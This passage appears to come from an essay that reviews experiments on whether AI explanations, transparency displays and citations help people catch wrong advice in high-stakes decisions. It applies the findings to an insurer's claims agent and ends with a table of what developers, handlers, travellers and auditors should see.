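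In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of the right recommendations with the detailed display and 88% with the simple one. The detailed display did not make them better at rejecting wrong ones. The researchers then pooled six experiments from their own programme and found that more transparency led to faster decisions, a lower workload, more trust and better overall accuracy. But the gain in accuracy came from accepting more good advice, not from rejecting more bad advice, and people became more biased towards agreeing.

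With the detailed display, people rejected a smaller share of good advice and caught about the same share of errors. That helps with routine work, but it does little for a task where accepting one error does more harm than a hundred unnecessary reviews.

Nobody has fully explained why Mercado and colleagues found that people were better at rejecting bad advice and Tatasciore and colleagues did not. One possibility is that an agent that states its uncertainty shows readers where its advice may be wrong, while readers given a display of its calculations, which is closer to a reasoning trace, have to find the weak point themselves.

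### People do not open more detail when the stakes rise

Tatasciore and colleagues also let people choose between the simple and detailed displays for each mission. This is a form of progressive disclosure, and one might hope that people would choose the detailed display when a mistake would have the worst consequences for them.

In the first experiment, higher stakes did not clearly make people want more detail. Some missions carried a higher risk, meaning that a wrong choice took more from the participant's bonus. People chose the detailed display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Difficulty did matter. On a ten-point scale, people rated the difficulty of the missions for which they wanted detail at 5.5 on average, and the others at 3.9. About one in six people never chose the detailed display, though it cost them nothing.

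Losing a bonus is a mild consequence, and a professional might behave differently, but the result is still a warning for the insurer. A handler may leave the evidence closed when a €50,000 claim looks easy because it has a clear invoice and a short recommendation. The software should open the evidence automatically above a certain level of harm.

High stakes did change behaviour in an earlier experiment on a similar task. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. On high-risk decisions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display led them to check less but did not make their decisions more accurate.

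Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since people decided faster without becoming less accurate. For high-impact work, it could equally be a drawback, because the calculator was an independent check and the display came from the same aid that had made the mistake. If a longer explanation leads the handler to skip a call to the hospital, the insurer ends up relying on a weak check instead of a strong one.

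Time pressure makes the problem worse. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a more transparent display could help people who had to decide quickly. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision, and they used the aid less accurately when they had 12. In Tatasciore and colleagues' summary of earlier evidence, more transparency does not appear to make up for the pressure. For an urgent surgery claim, the insurer would probably do better to give the handler more time, for example by guaranteeing the hospital a first payment, than to give them more to read.

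### Explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states on decisions that resemble real ones. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They also saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians were also shown an image that highlighted what the model had relied on.

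| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model, no explanation | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An engineer who saw that in a hundred images would probably realise that something was wrong with the model, but a clinician looking at one patient did not.

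Image highlights are a crude kind of explanation, and smaller studies suggest that they add little even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a highlighted image raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors set drug doses. The AI's suggestion influenced them strongly, but adding a list of the most important factors had no further effect. Whether a doctor called the explanation useful was unrelated to whether it had affected the dose.

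Written reasoning might do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

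Their other figures only weakly support that conclusion. The model was more accurate when it wrote out its steps, with 80% of diagnoses right compared with 75%, so radiologists who saw the steps had better advice to follow. When both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the steps and 30.6% without. In cases where the model did equally well in every format, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. The experiment is good evidence for making a model reason before it answers, but not for the claim that reading the reasoning protects doctors from wrong answers.

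A third format, in which the model listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did worse. When the model's first choice and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that choice 80% of the time. Listing alternatives apparently does less to make radiologists question the first choice than arguing against it does.

Citations carry a risk too, even though they are usually easier to check than reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

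In cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians who judged that none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgments determined which group each case fell into, so the misleading sources may have belonged to harder questions. No physician saw the AI's answer without sources, so the experiment did not test whether the citations did more good than harm.

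The totals still show how the stakes can affect whether the AI is worth using. With 110 corrections and 23 new errors, it is worth using unless the average new error does nearly five times as much harm as the average correction prevents. That is unlikely if the corrected and new errors are of the same kind, but quite possible if most corrections concern a choice of skin cream and one of the new errors is a missed melanoma.

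A link to clause 7 does not prove to the insurer that the clause decides the claim. If the claim is high-impact, someone should also search for a clause that supports the opposite decision.

### What the public wants when stakes rise

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants favoured AI systems that people can understand, regardless of how accurate or independent the AI was. They rated this as more important for decisions that have high stakes or share out scarce resources, but they still put accuracy first.

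By contrast, the participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' study did not ask for more detail when the risk rose, but the two groups were in different positions. Nussberger and colleagues asked people about AI decisions in general. Someone who might be refused a transplant or a loan may want an explanation so they can contest the decision or know that somebody can answer for it, which has nothing to do with catching errors on the spot. An operator who opens a detailed display has to do the work of reading it.

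Public demand is therefore a good reason to explain a serious refusal properly to the traveller, but it is not evidence that the same explanation would improve the handler's judgement.

### Rudin and London on opaque models

If explanations protect people so poorly, an insurer could avoid opaque models for its most serious decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

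Rudin's main argument is that any explanation simpler than the opaque model it describes must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the person relying on it can't tell which cases those are.

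Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the data are meaningful quantities, such as age or income, she finds that carefully built simple models often do as well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted it about as accurately as COMPAS did. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an understandable one performs equally well.

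The philosopher Alex John London defended the opposite priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, published the same year in response to the general demand for explainable AI rather than to Rudin in particular. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that medicine has a long record of plausible theories that supported useless or harmful treatments. He thinks careful tests of whether a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use protect patients better than an account of how it works.

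The disagreement between London and Rudin matters only when the understandable model is less accurate. London has no reason to prefer the opaque model when both perform equally well. Rudin's proposal allows the opaque model if it would save more patients, though she doubts that this happens often.

Rudin and London could each cite the biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Rudin could say that visible rules would have shown a model's reliance on irrelevant features before it reached a hospital. London could say that separate accuracy tests for patients over 80 would also have caught the problem, and that the clinicians who saw an explanation gained little from it. Both checks happen before anyone uses the model. The apartment-pricing experiments suggest that visible rules may help less once people are using it.

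A language model that reads letters and receipts has no equivalent that people can understand, so the insurer can follow Rudin's advice only for the final step of many claims, where ordinary software can apply clause 7. No short list of rules can settle other questions, such as whether an operation was an emergency.

For those, London's approach is the only one available, but it needs data, and serious cases are often rare. Suppose the insurer tests its agent on 40 past surgery claims and the agent gets them all right. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. With so little evidence that the agent is reliable, the insurer should have a doctor decide such claims and let the agent collect the documents.

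### What each audience should see

In the insurance example, the evidence for adding checks as the stakes rise is clearer than the evidence for showing more reasoning. The table below applies this to the €140 hotel claim and to a request to pay for emergency surgery abroad. "Evidence" means experiments support the choice, though none involved insurance claims. "Judgement" means the choice rests on argument, law or professional practice.

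| Audience | Routine: €140 hotel claim | Basis | High-impact: emergency surgery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and operators | A clear action log that marks failed steps | Evidence, from tests of log displays | The complete log, the raw trace kept for investigators, and reruns with one fact changed | Judgement, though hint experiments show why the trace is not enough |
| Claims handler | The recommendation, the unconfirmed refund, and links to the clause, receipt and airline record | Evidence, from tests of displays that people can check quickly | The same kind of evidence, already open, with the case against the recommendation | Partly evidence: people did not open more detail at higher risk, but the benefit of two-sided arguments is uncertain |
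| Claims handler | No extra approval step | Judgement, given how approval becomes a habit | A doctor's independent decision before any refusal | Judgement |
| Traveller | A short letter with the rule and the fact that decided the claim | Judgement | First what happens next and whom to call, then the reasons and what would have changed the result | Judgement, informed by the ICO's research with the public |
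| Auditors and regulators | A random sample of letters, compared with the logs | Judgement, supported by sampling theory | Every refusal, with its log, the time the handler spent and the results of any reruns | Judgement |
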